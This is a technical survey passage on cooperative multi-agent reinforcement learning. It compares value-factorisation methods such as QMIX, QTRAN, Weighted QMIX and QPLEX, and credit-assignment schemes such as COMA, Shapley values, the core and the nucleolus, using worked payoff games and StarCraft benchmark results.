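COMA's critic has no monotonic restriction, so it can learn all nine rewards exactly. Suppose it has done so and agent 2 plays A with probability p. For agent 1, A then has an expected reward of 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12, while B and C each have an expected reward of −12p. A is better only if p > 3/8. Agents that start with uniformly random policies play A a third of the time, just below this threshold, so an exact policy gradient makes both play A less. If both started above 3/8, the same gradient would take them to (A,A).

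COMA's credits do not change this, for the same reason as in Claus and Boutilier's game. Each agent receives a credit of +13.3 when both play A, but with a random partner the average credit is −0.9 for A and +0.4 for B or C.

*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) analyses the same failure for continuous actions and attributes it to policy gradients searching only near the current joint action. The proof by Lyu and colleagues, described earlier, casts doubt on the common belief that a centralised critic encourages cooperation. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also reports experiments in which the centralised critic often made learning less stable.

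A task with eight predators shows the effect at a larger scale. At least two predators must capture a prey together, and the team loses 2 points when one tries alone. In Rashid and colleagues' Weighted QMIX paper, QMIX never earned a positive score on this task. MADDPG and MASAC (a similar actor-critic method that also rewards random behaviour) did no better, although their critics can represent any payoffs.

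MADDPG updates one agent at a time while holding its teammates' actions at stored values. In a simple continuous coordination game, the resulting gradient can be zero at a point where the team could still improve. *FACMAC* (2020) instead evaluates the critic at the actions that all agents' current policies would choose. This helps when the stored actions are out of date, but not in Son's game, where the partner's current policy plays A too rarely.

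Other remedies change the average itself. Rashid and colleagues describe a method by Lauer and Riedmiller in which independent learners ignore any update that would lower a value estimate. In Son's game, each agent would then value A at 8 and B at 0, and both would choose A. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this method finds the best policy if the environment is deterministic and has a single best joint action. With random rewards, agents would overestimate actions that happened to get high rewards, so later methods reduce the size of downward updates instead of skipping them. Zhu and colleagues apply a similar optimism to longer tasks by having agents sample several possible next states and learn from the one with the highest value.

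### QTRAN: a free value function and a sum that points to its maximum

QTRAN, by Son and colleagues, separates the job of estimating the team's value from the job of choosing actions. One network learns a joint action value, Q_jt, with no monotonic restriction. The agents' utilities add up to a second quantity, as in VDN, and a third network learns an offset V that depends on the agents' histories but not on their actions. The utilities must satisfy two conditions:

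- at the joint action made up of the agents' own best actions, the sum of utilities plus V equals Q_jt;
- at every other joint action, the sum plus V is at least as large as Q_jt.

If both conditions hold, the agents' own best actions together maximise Q_jt, because the sum is largest at that joint action and equals Q_jt there, and Q_jt is never greater than the sum at any other joint action.

In Son's game, utilities of 4 for A and 0 for B and C satisfy both conditions with V = 0. The sums are 8 when both agents choose A, 4 when only one does, and 0 when neither does, against true rewards of 8, −12 and 0. The sum is 16 too high when only one agent chooses A, but the conditions allow that. If both agents instead preferred B, the conditions would require the sum for (B,B) plus V to equal 0 and the sum for (A,A) plus V to be at least 8. The sum for (A,A) would then exceed the sum for (B,B),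 so B could not be both agents' preferred action. The conditions therefore cannot hold when both agents prefer B, and the loss keeps pushing them away from that choice.

QTRAN trains with three losses. The first trains Q_jt from rewards in the usual way, the second penalises any gap between Q_jt and the sum at the agents' preferred joint action, and the third penalises the sum only where it is too low. Checking the conditions at every joint action would take far too much computation, so the learner checks only the sampled ones and treats the conditions as penalties, which may leave them unmet. Amato adds that the proofs show that QTRAN satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every value function that does.

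In practice QTRAN solves small games but does poorly on larger ones. Hu and colleagues found that it recovered every payoff in two such small games. Rashid and colleagues could not get good results from it on a StarCraft map with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, and on a smaller mixed map it took far longer than VDN and QMIX to reach the same level. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the penalties.

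### Weighted QMIX: count the good joint actions more

Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's monotonic mixing but weights the errors in its loss. Errors on joint actions that might be the best get full weight, and the rest get a smaller weight α. The learner also trains a second joint value function, with its own agent networks and an unrestricted mixing network. At each update, it selects the best next joint action from the agents' utilities and uses the second function's value for that action in the training target.

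In Tao's variant of Son's game, the best unweighted fit ranked A last. If (A,A) keeps full weight and every other joint action gets a weight of 0.1, the error of ranking A first drops from 410 to 41. Any fit that ranks another action above A for either agent now has an error of at least 58. Both agents therefore choose A, but the estimates for most other joint actions are poor.

The best joint action is unknown during training, so Rashid and colleagues propose two rules for setting the weights. The central rule gives full weight to the agents' current preferred joint action and to any other joint action whose training target exceeds the preferred action's value. The optimistic rule gives full weight whenever Q_tot is below the target, so the learner corrects underestimates faster than overestimates, much as the successors to Lauer and Riedmiller's method do.

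In the Weighted QMIX paper they prove that, for a small enough α, the weighted fit has its maximum at the best joint action for any payoffs. The proof works for α below

Δ²(1 − γ)² / (R² × |U|ⁿ)

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best values, R is the range of the rewards, γ is the discount factor, and |U|ⁿ is the number of joint actions. In Son's game this comes to 0.018. For ten agents with ten actions each it is below one in ten billion, so nearly all the data would count for almost nothing. The formula is only a sufficient condition, and larger values can work, as 0.1 does above. Rashid and colleagues used 0.1 in the predator task and 0.5 or 0.75 on the StarCraft maps, where very small weights made performance much worse.

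Both versions of Weighted QMIX learned the predator task faster than QTRAN. QMIX with only the weights or only the unrestricted network failed to learn it. Weighted QMIX was also more robust to exploration. When the agents reduced their random actions over a million steps instead of 50,000, both versions clearly outperformed QMIX on two of the easier StarCraft maps. But Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX on *corridor*, a map where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings. A different design for the unrestricted network recovered much of the loss, so the additional network can itself cause failure.

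### QPLEX: IGM and nothing more

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, build IGM into the network without requiring monotonicity. They split each agent's utility into its highest value and an advantage, which is the utility minus that highest value. An agent's advantage is therefore zero for its preferred action and negative for the others. The team value is

Q_tot = V_tot + λ_1 A_1 + … + λ_n A_n

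where V_tot is the sum of the agents' highest values and A_i is agent i's advantage, after a network that sees all the agents' histories has rescaled both. Each weight λ_i is positive, but it can depend on the whole joint action. When every agent takes its preferred action, all the advantages are zero and Q_tot equals V_tot. At any other joint action, at least one advantage is negative, so Q_tot is lower.

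QPLEX can fit Son's game exactly, for example with a V_tot of 8 and an advantage for each agent of 0 for A and −1 for B and C. If one agent deviates from A, a weight of 20 on its advantage gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both deviate, weights of 4 each give 8 − 8 = 0. QMIX cannot do this because it uses the same mixing function for all joint actions, while QPLEX can change its weights from one joint action to the next.

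Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every value function that satisfies IGM, and its network guarantees IGM throughout training. However, QPLEX needs an attention network to compute the weights from the joint history and joint action, and it gives looser control over what the values mean. Training can also still fail to find the right utilities. In the predator task, QPLEX failed along with QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues take as a sign that some value functions are hard to learn even for a network that can represent them.

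### A game that no IGM method can represent

QPLEX's claim covers value functions that satisfy IGM, so it leaves out some very simple games. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses the XOR game, in which the two agents receive 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise, as in the junction game of the previous section.

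In their proof, the actions are 1 and 2, and the joint actions (1,2) and (2,1) are both best. If agent 1 has a higher utility for action 1, then under IGM a joint action can be best only if agent 1 plays 1, so (2,1) must have a value below 1. The same argument applies to any other strict preference. If neither agent has a preference, all four joint actions are best and must have the same value. No choice of utilities therefore gives the true payoffs. Fu and colleagues fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the game with equal weight on all joint actions, and none reached zero error in six runs.

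Separate policies, by contrast, can represent either solution, for instance with agent 1 always playing 1 and agent 2 always playing 2. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policy gradients can learn one of the two, because random sampling moves them off the balance point where the gradient is zero. A single policy shared by both agents cannot represent either solution. If both play action 1 with probability α, they choose different actions with probability 2α(1 − α), which is never more than 0.5.

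The theorem is about representing payoffs, and agents can act well without exact payoffs. The best monotonic fit to the XOR game gives one of the two good joint actions its true value of 1 and all the others a value of 1/3. Rashid and colleagues derive this for an equivalent game, where the fit could equally well give the value of 1 to the other good joint action. In both cases, the agents pick a joint action that earns the full reward. When the data are random, however, VDN learns the same utility for every action, so the agents have no basis for choosing.

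The result also depends on how strictly IGM is defined. Fu and colleagues require the agents' preferred actions to generate every best joint action, while Tao and colleagues require only that they generate some of them. The XOR payoffs satisfy IGM under Tao and colleagues' definition. QPLEX's weights must be positive, so it cannot give (1,2) and (2,1) exactly equal values, but it can make the difference arbitrarily small. Its failure to reach zero error in the experiment therefore reflects limits in training more than limits in what it can represent.

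The 0.5 limit on shared policies also applies only to agents with the same policy and the same input, so it disappears if the shared network receives each agent's index. Fu and colleagues recommend separate or agent-specific policies for this reason, and found that such policies improved multi-agent PPO in many StarCraft and football tasks. They also tried policies in which each agent sees the actions chosen by the agents before it. These policies can represent both solutions at once, but the agents have to communicate while they act.

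### Mixing with no constraint

Each method so far restricts the value function or adds extra components to preserve IGM. Hu and colleagues propose removing the restriction by letting QMIX's mixing weights take any sign. They argue that IGM will emerge by itself, provided that the agents mostly take their preferred actions during training.

An unrestricted mixing network can fit every payoff and still lead agents to choose the wrong actions. In Son's game, suppose each agent has a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B and C. The mixer can output 8 when both utilities are 0, −12 when one is 1, and 0 when both are 1. Every prediction is right, yet each agent prefers B or C, so the team earns 0 instead of 8. Hu and colleagues accept that such solutions exist, but their central theorem is that they are unstable, so that training drifts away from them and settles only where IGM holds.

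The proof studies a one-step game with known payoffs. The agents choose actions with probabilities that depend on their utilities and concentrate on the preferred action, and the loss is

L(q) = Σ μ(a | q) × (y(a) − Q_tot(a))²

where q is the list of all utilities, a is a joint action, μ(a | q) is its probability, and y(a) is its true payoff. According to the theorem, at a perfect fit that violates IGM the loss curves downwards in some direction, by an amount proportional to the gap between the best payoff and the payoff of the agents' current choice. A small disturbance would then grow.

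The loss cannot curve downwards at a perfect fit, because the loss is smooth and a perfect fit is a minimum. The loss is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so it is never below zero, and a perfect fit makes it exactly zero. At that point, its second derivative in a direction v is 2 Σ μ(a | q) × (the rate at which Q_tot(a) changes along v)², which is zero or positive. The other terms, including those from changes in the probabilities, are zero because they all contain the prediction error as a factor.

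The appendix does not establish the theorem. For perfect fits that satisfy IGM, it derives a positive curvature of this squared form, but no step requires the agents' choice to be the best one, so the same steps give non-negative curvature for fits that violate IGM. For those fits, the appendix introduces a difference between payoffs without deriving it from the loss, which contains only prediction errors. It also assumes that one agent can always raise the payoff by switching to its part of the best joint action. This assumption fails in Son's game, the kind of game that motivates the paper, where an agent that switches from (B,B) to A lowers the payoff from 0 to −12.

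The analysis also departs from the algorithm by differentiating the loss through the agents' action probabilities. Q-learning instead samples joint actions from the replay buffer and updates the networks in proportion to the prediction errors. If every error is zero, the networks do not change, even if their perfect fit violates IGM.

The experiments have to be judged without support from the theorem. Hu and colleagues trained four methods on the version of Son's game that gives a reward of 12 for (A,A), and the methods learned the following values.

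| Joint actions | True reward | Unrestricted mixing | QTRAN | QPLEX | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | −12.0 |
| One plays A | −12 | −12.0 | −12.0 | −17.8 to −14.6 | −12.0 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −44.9 to −44.0 | about 0 |
| **Agents' choice** | A | A | A | A | B or C |

Unrestricted mixing recovered the payoffs and chose the best joint action in this game and in a second one, where QMIX got a payoff of 10 instead of 12. Hu and colleagues count QPLEX among the methods that failed, and its values for rarely played joint actions are far off. But its agents chose the best joint action in both games. QPLEX can represent these payoffs, so the errors come from training. These errors do no harm in a one-step game, and in a longer task they would matter only if the team reached joint actions whose values were wrong.

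The larger experiments do not isolate the effect of removing the constraint. The full method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each, but it includes two other changes. It adds a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. It also computes the training target from the value of the next joint action the agents took instead of the best one, because without IGM the agents' preferred actions may not form the best joint action. When Hu and colleagues removed only the monotonic restriction from QMIX, it did very poorly on the map where three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. Adding the bonus or the new target to ordinary QMIX did not consistently help either. The combination works on those maps, but the ablation contradicts the claim that near-greedy exploration is enough by itself. On two other maps, the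 method only matched QMIX and learned more slowly.

There is some independent support for the idea that StarCraft teams can do without IGM. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) reports that its mixing network did as well or slightly better on three StarCraft scenarios when the researchers relaxed IGM. The paper also notes that relaxing it makes execution harder, because agents whose individual best actions no longer form the best joint action have to search for that joint action while they act, often with the help of another network.

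### Why the right choice may not last

Tao and colleagues propose a way to study whether training corrects a wrong choice. They take the agents' current preferred joint action, compute the weights and other terms that depend on it, and find the best fit with those terms held fixed. If the agents still prefer the same joint action under the new fit, they call that action a stable point. A method is safe only if the best joint action is stable and no worse joint action is.

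Weighted QMIX can fail the first requirement, despite its theorem. The following game shows how, assuming all four joint actions appear equally often in the data.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the team has found (A,A), so this joint action has full weight and the others have weight α. Ranking A first for agent 1 requires a fitted value for (A,B) at least as high as that for (B,B). The best such fit sets both to 1.5, with an error of 4.5α. Ranking B first requires a fitted value for (B,A) at least as high as that for (A,A). The best such fit sets both to the same value between 3 and 4, with an error below α. Ranking B first gives a lower error for every α, so agent 1 switches to B and the reward drops from 4 to 3. If α is below 1/9, the next fit switches agent 1 back to A, and the team alternates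 between rewards of 4 and 3. With a larger α, the reward stays at 3.

The theorem in the Weighted QMIX paper guarantees that the best joint action is among the maxima of Q_tot. That holds here, but the best joint action is tied with (B,A), and the agents act on their utilities, which favour B. The proof assumes that if the utilities favour a different joint action, that action must have a strictly higher Q_tot than the best one, which is false when the two are tied.

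QPLEX has the opposite weakness, because its best joint action is stable but so are some worse ones. If the agents in Son's game prefer B, QPLEX cannot value any joint action above (B,B). Most of the data comes from (B,B), which keeps that value near 0, so the highest value QPLEX can give (A,A) is also about 0. It reaches that value by shrinking the weights λ for (A,A) towards zero. The gradient that could raise the utilities of A passes through these weights, so it shrinks too. ResQ, a third method, combines a monotonic mixer with a correction that can only lower values. Tao and colleagues prove that its only stable point is the best joint action, but that the fit can tie there, so the team can reach the best joint action and then leave it.

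Tao and colleagues' own method, MRVF, looks for the best joint action over several rounds of fitting instead of one. In each round, the learner replaces every payoff with its improvement over the previous round's choice, counting anything worse as zero. In the variant with 8, 5 and 3 for matching pairs, the first round picks (C,C), worth 5. In the second round, (A,A) has a target of 3 and everything else has a target of 0, so the fit picks (A,A). In the third round, nothing improves on 8, so the team keeps (A,A). They prove that each round improves on the last until it reaches the best joint action, provided that the fits are exact and that exploration is small and randomises the whole joint action at once.

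In exchange, MRVF gives up decentralised execution. In each round, every agent's network requires the joint action that the team preferred in the previous round, and deciding when to stop requires the joint value network. Tao and colleagues describe the method as multi-round communication, so it would not suit a team that cannot communicate while acting.

In experiments on the predator task, performance depended heavily on the penalty for a lone capture. With no penalty, all the methods did well. With a penalty of 2 points, Weighted QMIX still performed adequately. With a penalty of 5 points, the existing methods avoided capturing at all and earned about zero, while MRVF did best. On the StarCraft maps, where one agent's action in a single step usually changes little, QMIX and another monotonic method were among the strongest.

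## What is missed by judging agents one at a time?

Even a learned team value that fits the payoffs perfectly must be divided among the agents. Difference rewards and COMA divide it by changing one agent's action while keeping the teammates' actions fixed. Two small cases show what this comparison misses. In each case, two agents can either act or stay idle, both choose to act, and the team earns 1.

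In the redundant case, either agent could have done the job alone. With idling as the default action, each agent's difference reward is 0, because the team would still have earned 1 if that agent had stayed idle. In the joint case, the job takes both agents. If either had stayed idle, the team would have earned 0, so each difference reward is 1, and they sum to 2 even though the team's reward is only 1.

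If each agent acts half the time, COMA's baseline is 1 in the redundant case, because the partner's action already secures the reward, so each agent gets a credit of 0. In the joint case the baseline is 0.5, so each agent gets a credit of 0.5.

Implicit methods have trouble with redundancy too. If each agent acts half the time, VDN's best additive fit gives a value of 1.25 when both agents in the redundant pair act, and 0.75 when both agents in the joint pair act. *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation* (2023) tested tasks that needed only some of the agents. As the number of spare agents grew, VDN and QMIX gradually did worse and their results varied more.

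### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings in 1953. It starts from a function v that gives the earnings of every possible subgroup, or coalition. Imagine assembling the full group one player at a time and paying each player the amount by which the earnings rise when that player joins. A player's Shapley value is this payment averaged over every order in which the group could assemble:

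φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions C that do not contain player i, where |C| is the number of players in C and n is the number in the full group. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before player i.

In the redundant case, whichever agent joins first raises the reward from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each agent joins first in half of the orders, so each gets one half. In the joint case, the agent that joins last adds the whole reward, so each again gets one half.

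| Credit to each agent when both act | Either agent could do the job | The job takes both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 | 1 |
| COMA | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared advantage | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values always add up to what the full group earns (efficiency). Two players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything gets zero. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a known result that only the Shapley value combines efficiency and symmetry with the rule that a player's share depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they rise. In this literature, "fair" usually means having these properties. However, Shapley values can hide whether an agent was needed, because two agents each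 get half the credit both when either could have succeeded alone and when success required both.

### Bringing the Shapley value into training

A learner rarely observes the reward a smaller coalition would earn, because every agent in a cooperative team is present at every step. It therefore has to decide what action to assign to an absent agent and estimate the resulting reward. A team of n agents also has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten agents and more than 134 million for 27.

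*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of these methods, SQDDPG. Each agent has a network that takes the state, the agent's own action and the actions of the teammates that joined the coalition before it, with zeros for everyone else's actions. The network outputs the agent's marginal contribution directly, instead of learning two coalition values and subtracting them. The learner averages this output over M randomly drawn coalitions to get the agent's credit, and the agent moves its action in the direction that raises this credit, as in MADDPG.

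Since no agent receives its own reward, SQDDPG trains all the networks together so that their credits add up to the team's target. This makes it less explicit than its name suggests, because the credits are learned by fitting a sum, as in VDN. The sum also doesn't determine each agent's contribution. If agent 1 joins before agent 2, any credit for agent 1 gives the same loss as long as agent 2's credit makes up the rest of the return.

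Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested SQDDPG on small navigation and pursuit tasks, where it learned faster than the alternatives, and on simulated road junctions with up to 20 cars. On the hardest road layout it avoided all collisions in 87% of episodes, against 85% for COMA and 84% for MADDPG. Sampling more coalitions (a larger M) sped up learning in the navigation task, but M = 1 reached nearly the same final performance, so the remaining experiments used a single sample.

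Shapley Counterfactual Credits, Li and colleagues' method, returns to an ordinary central critic and obtains the coalition values by zeroing out actions. For each agent at each time step, the learner draws five random groups containing that agent. In each group, it zeros the actions of the agent's partners, then those of the whole group, and counts the drop from the critic's first estimate to its second as the agent's marginal contribution. The average over the five groups becomes the target for the agent's utility.

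The critic never trains on blank actions, so these estimates are extrapolations. Li and colleagues accept that sampling also loosens the fairness properties, so the credits may no longer sum exactly to the total or be equal for interchangeable agents. Drawing groups from random joining orders reproduces the Shapley weights, while drawing every group with equal probability gives the Banzhaf index instead, whose shares need not sum to the total.

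Li and colleagues justify the sampling by noting that the number of orders grows factorially, but many orders share the same coalitions. A team of eight has 40,320 orders and only 256 coalitions, and five samples per agent take up to 80 critic evaluations. For three marines, evaluating all eight coalitions would take fewer critic evaluations than sampling. Sampling becomes essential only for teams larger than the ones they tested.

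Their StarCraft II experiments date from 2021. The table gives the mean percentage of battles won after 20,000 training episodes, or 50,000 on the last map.

| Map | VDN | QMIX | COMA | QPD | SQDDPG | Shapley Counterfactual Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 65 | 99 |
| 8 marines a side | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 97 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots a side | 100 | 100 | 45 | 98 | 55 | 100 |
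| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots a side | 85 | 90 | 15 | 72 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots a side | 69 | 67 | 3 | 80 | 1 | 90 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

The comparison with QPD is the most informative because both methods use the same critic design and differ mainly in how they divide its value. Shapley credits scored 10 and 15 points higher than QPD on the last two maps and 12 points lower on the map with the Colossus. Li and colleagues suggest that shooting the enemy Colossus first matters more there than cooperation, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. They also tested a version without Shapley averaging, but only on the three easiest maps. The averaging helped on the two marine maps and made training steadier, but gave no advantage on the third.

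Later work has concentrated on stability. *Shapley Machine* (2025), which trains agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, makes the learned credits satisfy the properties of the Shapley value instead of computing the credits from its formula. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise attributes the instability of earlier Shapley methods to the many coalition values they have to learn.

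### Credit for groups of different sizes

*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* starts with the example of a warehouse in which three agents carry a fridge together while a fourth does nothing. Its method, MACA, extends COMA's comparison from one agent to a group by comparing how well the team did with how well it would have done if the whole group had redrawn its actions.

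MACA computes this for three groups and takes a weighted average of the results. One group is the agent alone, which gives COMA's credit, and another is the whole team, which gives the shared advantage. The third contains the teammates most closely related to the agent at that moment. MACA selects every teammate whose attention weight in the critic is above a threshold. These attention weights measure how strongly the network links one agent's observations to another's. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights of the average, favouring settings that raise the team's reward from one policy update to the next.

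In the opening cases, if MACA weighted the agent alone and the pair equally, each agent would get a credit of 0.125 when one agent could do the job and 0.625 when the job takes both. Every group includes the agent receiving credit, so the proof that COMA's baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged also applies to MACA. With an exact critic, MACA's credits therefore change only how noisy learning is.

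The structure of MACA's critic also limits what it can learn about groups. Its last layer is linear in the agents' action probabilities so that the critic can compute each average in one pass. If that layer receives the agents' actions side by side, it can only add up their effects, so the critic cannot fit either opening case. Each group's credit is then the sum of its members' separate advantages.

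MACA still won far more often than the other methods on SMACv2, a more random version of the StarCraft benchmark. Across six maps, it won between 63% and 79% of battles, 17 to 35 percentage points more than the best other method on each map. On the map with ten Protoss units a side, removing the group of related teammates from the method lowered the win rate from 76% to 53%. Using only the whole-team baseline with the same critic gave 56%, so the more elaborate critic was not the main reason for the gain. Each result is an average of five training runs.

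### The core and the nucleolus

The core, another idea from cooperative game theory, is the set of divisions that distribute exactly what the full group earns and give every coalition at least what it could earn on its own, so that no coalition would reject them. In the joint case, any split without negative shares is in the core. In the redundant case, the core is empty because each agent could earn 1 alone and there is only 1 to share.

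Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, use this idea to protect promising actions by part of a team. Their method, CORA, first estimates the advantage of each sampled coalition, which is the expected return if its members keep the actions they took and everyone else redraws from their policies, minus the state value. CORA then looks for individual credits that sum to the team's advantage and give each coalition at least its own advantage minus a slack ε. It minimizes ε, with a mild penalty on uneven credits, and uses the resulting credits in a PPO update.

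In their three-agent example, the joint action the agents tried has an advantage of −2. Agents 2 and 3 together have an advantage of 5, so their actions would have done well if agent 1 had followed its usual policy. The other pairs have advantages of 1 (agents 1 and 2) and 0 (agents 1 and 3), and the single agents have −1, −2 and −2. The rules divide the blame as follows.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents 2 and 3 together |
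|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| COMA | −7 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Shapley value | −1.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Core allocation given by Ji and colleagues | −4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the core allocation clearly encourages agents 2 and 3 to repeat what they did. For two agents, the smallest-slack rule gives the same credits as the Shapley value whenever the core is empty, so the two differ mainly in larger teams.

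Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds on how much more probable a coalition's actions become after an update, but these bounds do not guarantee a higher team return. By default, CORA evaluates about half of all coalitions, and that number doubles with every added agent. But they also prove that a sample of coalitions that grows roughly in proportion to team size is enough to satisfy most of the coalition constraints. In a five-agent test, CORA still gave competitive results with 10 of the 30 coalitions.

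CORA beat MAPPO and HAPPO, a variant that updates the agents one after another, on all five StarCraft maps and all three football tasks, with eight runs each. HAPPO was slightly ahead on one of five robot-control tasks. Ji and colleagues did not compare CORA with COMA or a Shapley method on these benchmarks. CORA also trains two additional critics that MAPPO lacks, so the results are stronger evidence for the whole method than for its use of the core.

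The nucleolus gives a single division of the reward even when the core is empty. A coalition's excess is what it could earn alone minus what its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds the largest excess to Q-learning as a constraint and uses a separate network to estimate what each coalition could earn. The aim is for the agents to split into small groups that handle different parts of a task.

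The method from Li, Cao and colleagues won about 80% of battles on a StarCraft map with eight marines against nine, where VDN won about 50% and QMIX about 40%. On *corridor* it passed 90%, against nearly 80% for VDN and at most 20% for QMIX. In a pursuit task it learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final result. It is less clear whether small groups explain the gains. Each agent belongs to exactly one group, so summing values by group gives the same total as summing them by agent, and the grouping does not affect that part of the training target. The evidence for the groups comes from observing which units fought together in three battles, with no comparison to how QMIX's units divide up. Li, Cao and colleagues leave larger teams, and the computation needed to find the nucleolus for them, to future work.

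### Does credit have to be fair?

An agent's fair share of a past reward can have the opposite sign from a useful signal for its next update. Suppose that in the redundant case each active agent also costs the team 0.2 in fuel. The team earns 0.6 if both act and 0.8 if only one does, so one of them should stop. Each agent's difference reward is −0.2, which correctly penalises acting when the other agent is also acting. For the Shapley value, count an absent agent as idle. Joining first adds 0.8 and joining second subtracts 0.2. Averaging the two gives each agent +0.3 for acting, whereas it would get 0 for idling. Agents that maximise their Shapley credits therefore both keep acting, and the team stays at 0.6.

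The problem comes from the half of the Shapley value that measures what an agent would have added if its partner had been absent, even though the partner was there. If the partner acts with probability q, acting changes the team's expected reward by 0.8 − q, while the average Shapley credit for acting is 0.8 − 0.5q. The credit therefore stays positive even when q exceeds 0.8 and acting lowers the expected reward. A redundant action may deserve half the reward in a bonus scheme but zero or negative credit in a policy update.

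The problem comes from making absent agents idle, not from averaging over coalitions. If absent agents instead redraw their actions from their current policies, as in CORA's coalition advantages, adding agent i's action to any coalition changes the expected return by the same amount, averaged over what the teammates do. That amount is agent i's true average advantage, so the Shapley credit has the same average as COMA's and follows the gradient of the team's return. It is also less noisy in the opening cases (without the fuel cost), where the credit for acting varies between 0.125 and 0.375 depending on the partner, while COMA's varies between 0 and 0.5. SQDDPG and Shapley Counterfactual Credits both blank out absent agents and so lose this guarantee. CORA also loses it, because the core allocation does not preserve the average. In the redundant case, it credits acting with 0.375 more than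 idling on average, when the true difference is 0.5.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found a related problem when they used the Shapley value to divide blame for a team's shortfall from its best possible return. They defined a coalition's value as how much its members could improve the return by switching to their best policies while the other agents kept theirs. Under this definition, an agent can receive more blame after changing to a policy that raises the team's return. For example, suppose agent 2 always plays L in this game.

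| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays X** | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1 plays Y** | 1 | 1 |

If agent 1 plays X, the team earns 0 and the Shapley value assigns agent 1 a blame of 0.5. If it switches to Y, the team earns 1 but its blame rises to 4.5, because Y rules out the 10 that the pair could reach together. Blaming each agent only for what it could fix alone avoids this rise, but the total blame can then exceed the team's shortfall. If both agents idle in the redundant case, each could have earned the missing 1 alone, so the blame adds up to 2. For a learning team, the Shapley value's behaviour is not obviously a defect. It points agent 1 towards the best joint action, which the policy gradient would not do while agent 2 keeps playing L.

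Wang, Zhang and colleagues defend Shapley credits on theoretical grounds. They argue that in a convex game, where larger groups gain at least as much from a new member as smaller ones do, the Shapley value lies in the core, and that a division in the core leads to the highest team value. In *SHAQ*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to Q-learning and prove that their update converges to an optimal joint policy under certain conditions on how the team value splits.

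The redundant case falls outside this theory, since two agents who could each earn 1 alone earn only 1 together. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) also states its stability result only for convex games, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee convexity in applications. The condition that they and the SHAQ paper state is weaker than convexity, since it requires only that two separate groups earn at least as much together as apart. For example, if three agents earn 1 together and any two of them can also earn 1, the game meets this condition. But a stable split would have to give each pair at least 1, which takes a total of 1.5. The core is therefore empty, so the Shapley value of one third each cannot lie in it.

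When every agent plays its best action, SHAQ gives them all the same share of the team's value, which Wang, Gu and colleagues describe as extremely fair. Under Shapley's own properties, however, an agent that contributes nothing should get zero. The paper allows for this with a correction term for each agent, but it also requires that no correction be negative and that the corrections, multiplied by positive weights, sum to zero. These requirements make every correction zero, so an agent that contributes nothing still gets an equal share.

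Game design gives a better argument for Shapley shares. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) proves that if individual rewards must add up to the team's welfare and every game must have a stable outcome, where no agent gains by deviating alone, the rewards must be generalised weighted Shapley values. Marginal-contribution rewards, which work like difference rewards, also guarantee stable outcomes, but they do not add up to the team's welfare. The argument is strong when the rewards are used as payment or when a method learns its credits from their sum, as SQDDPG does. COMA does not need its credits to add up. A stable outcome can also be a poor one, as with the two agents that both burn fuel on a job that needs only one.

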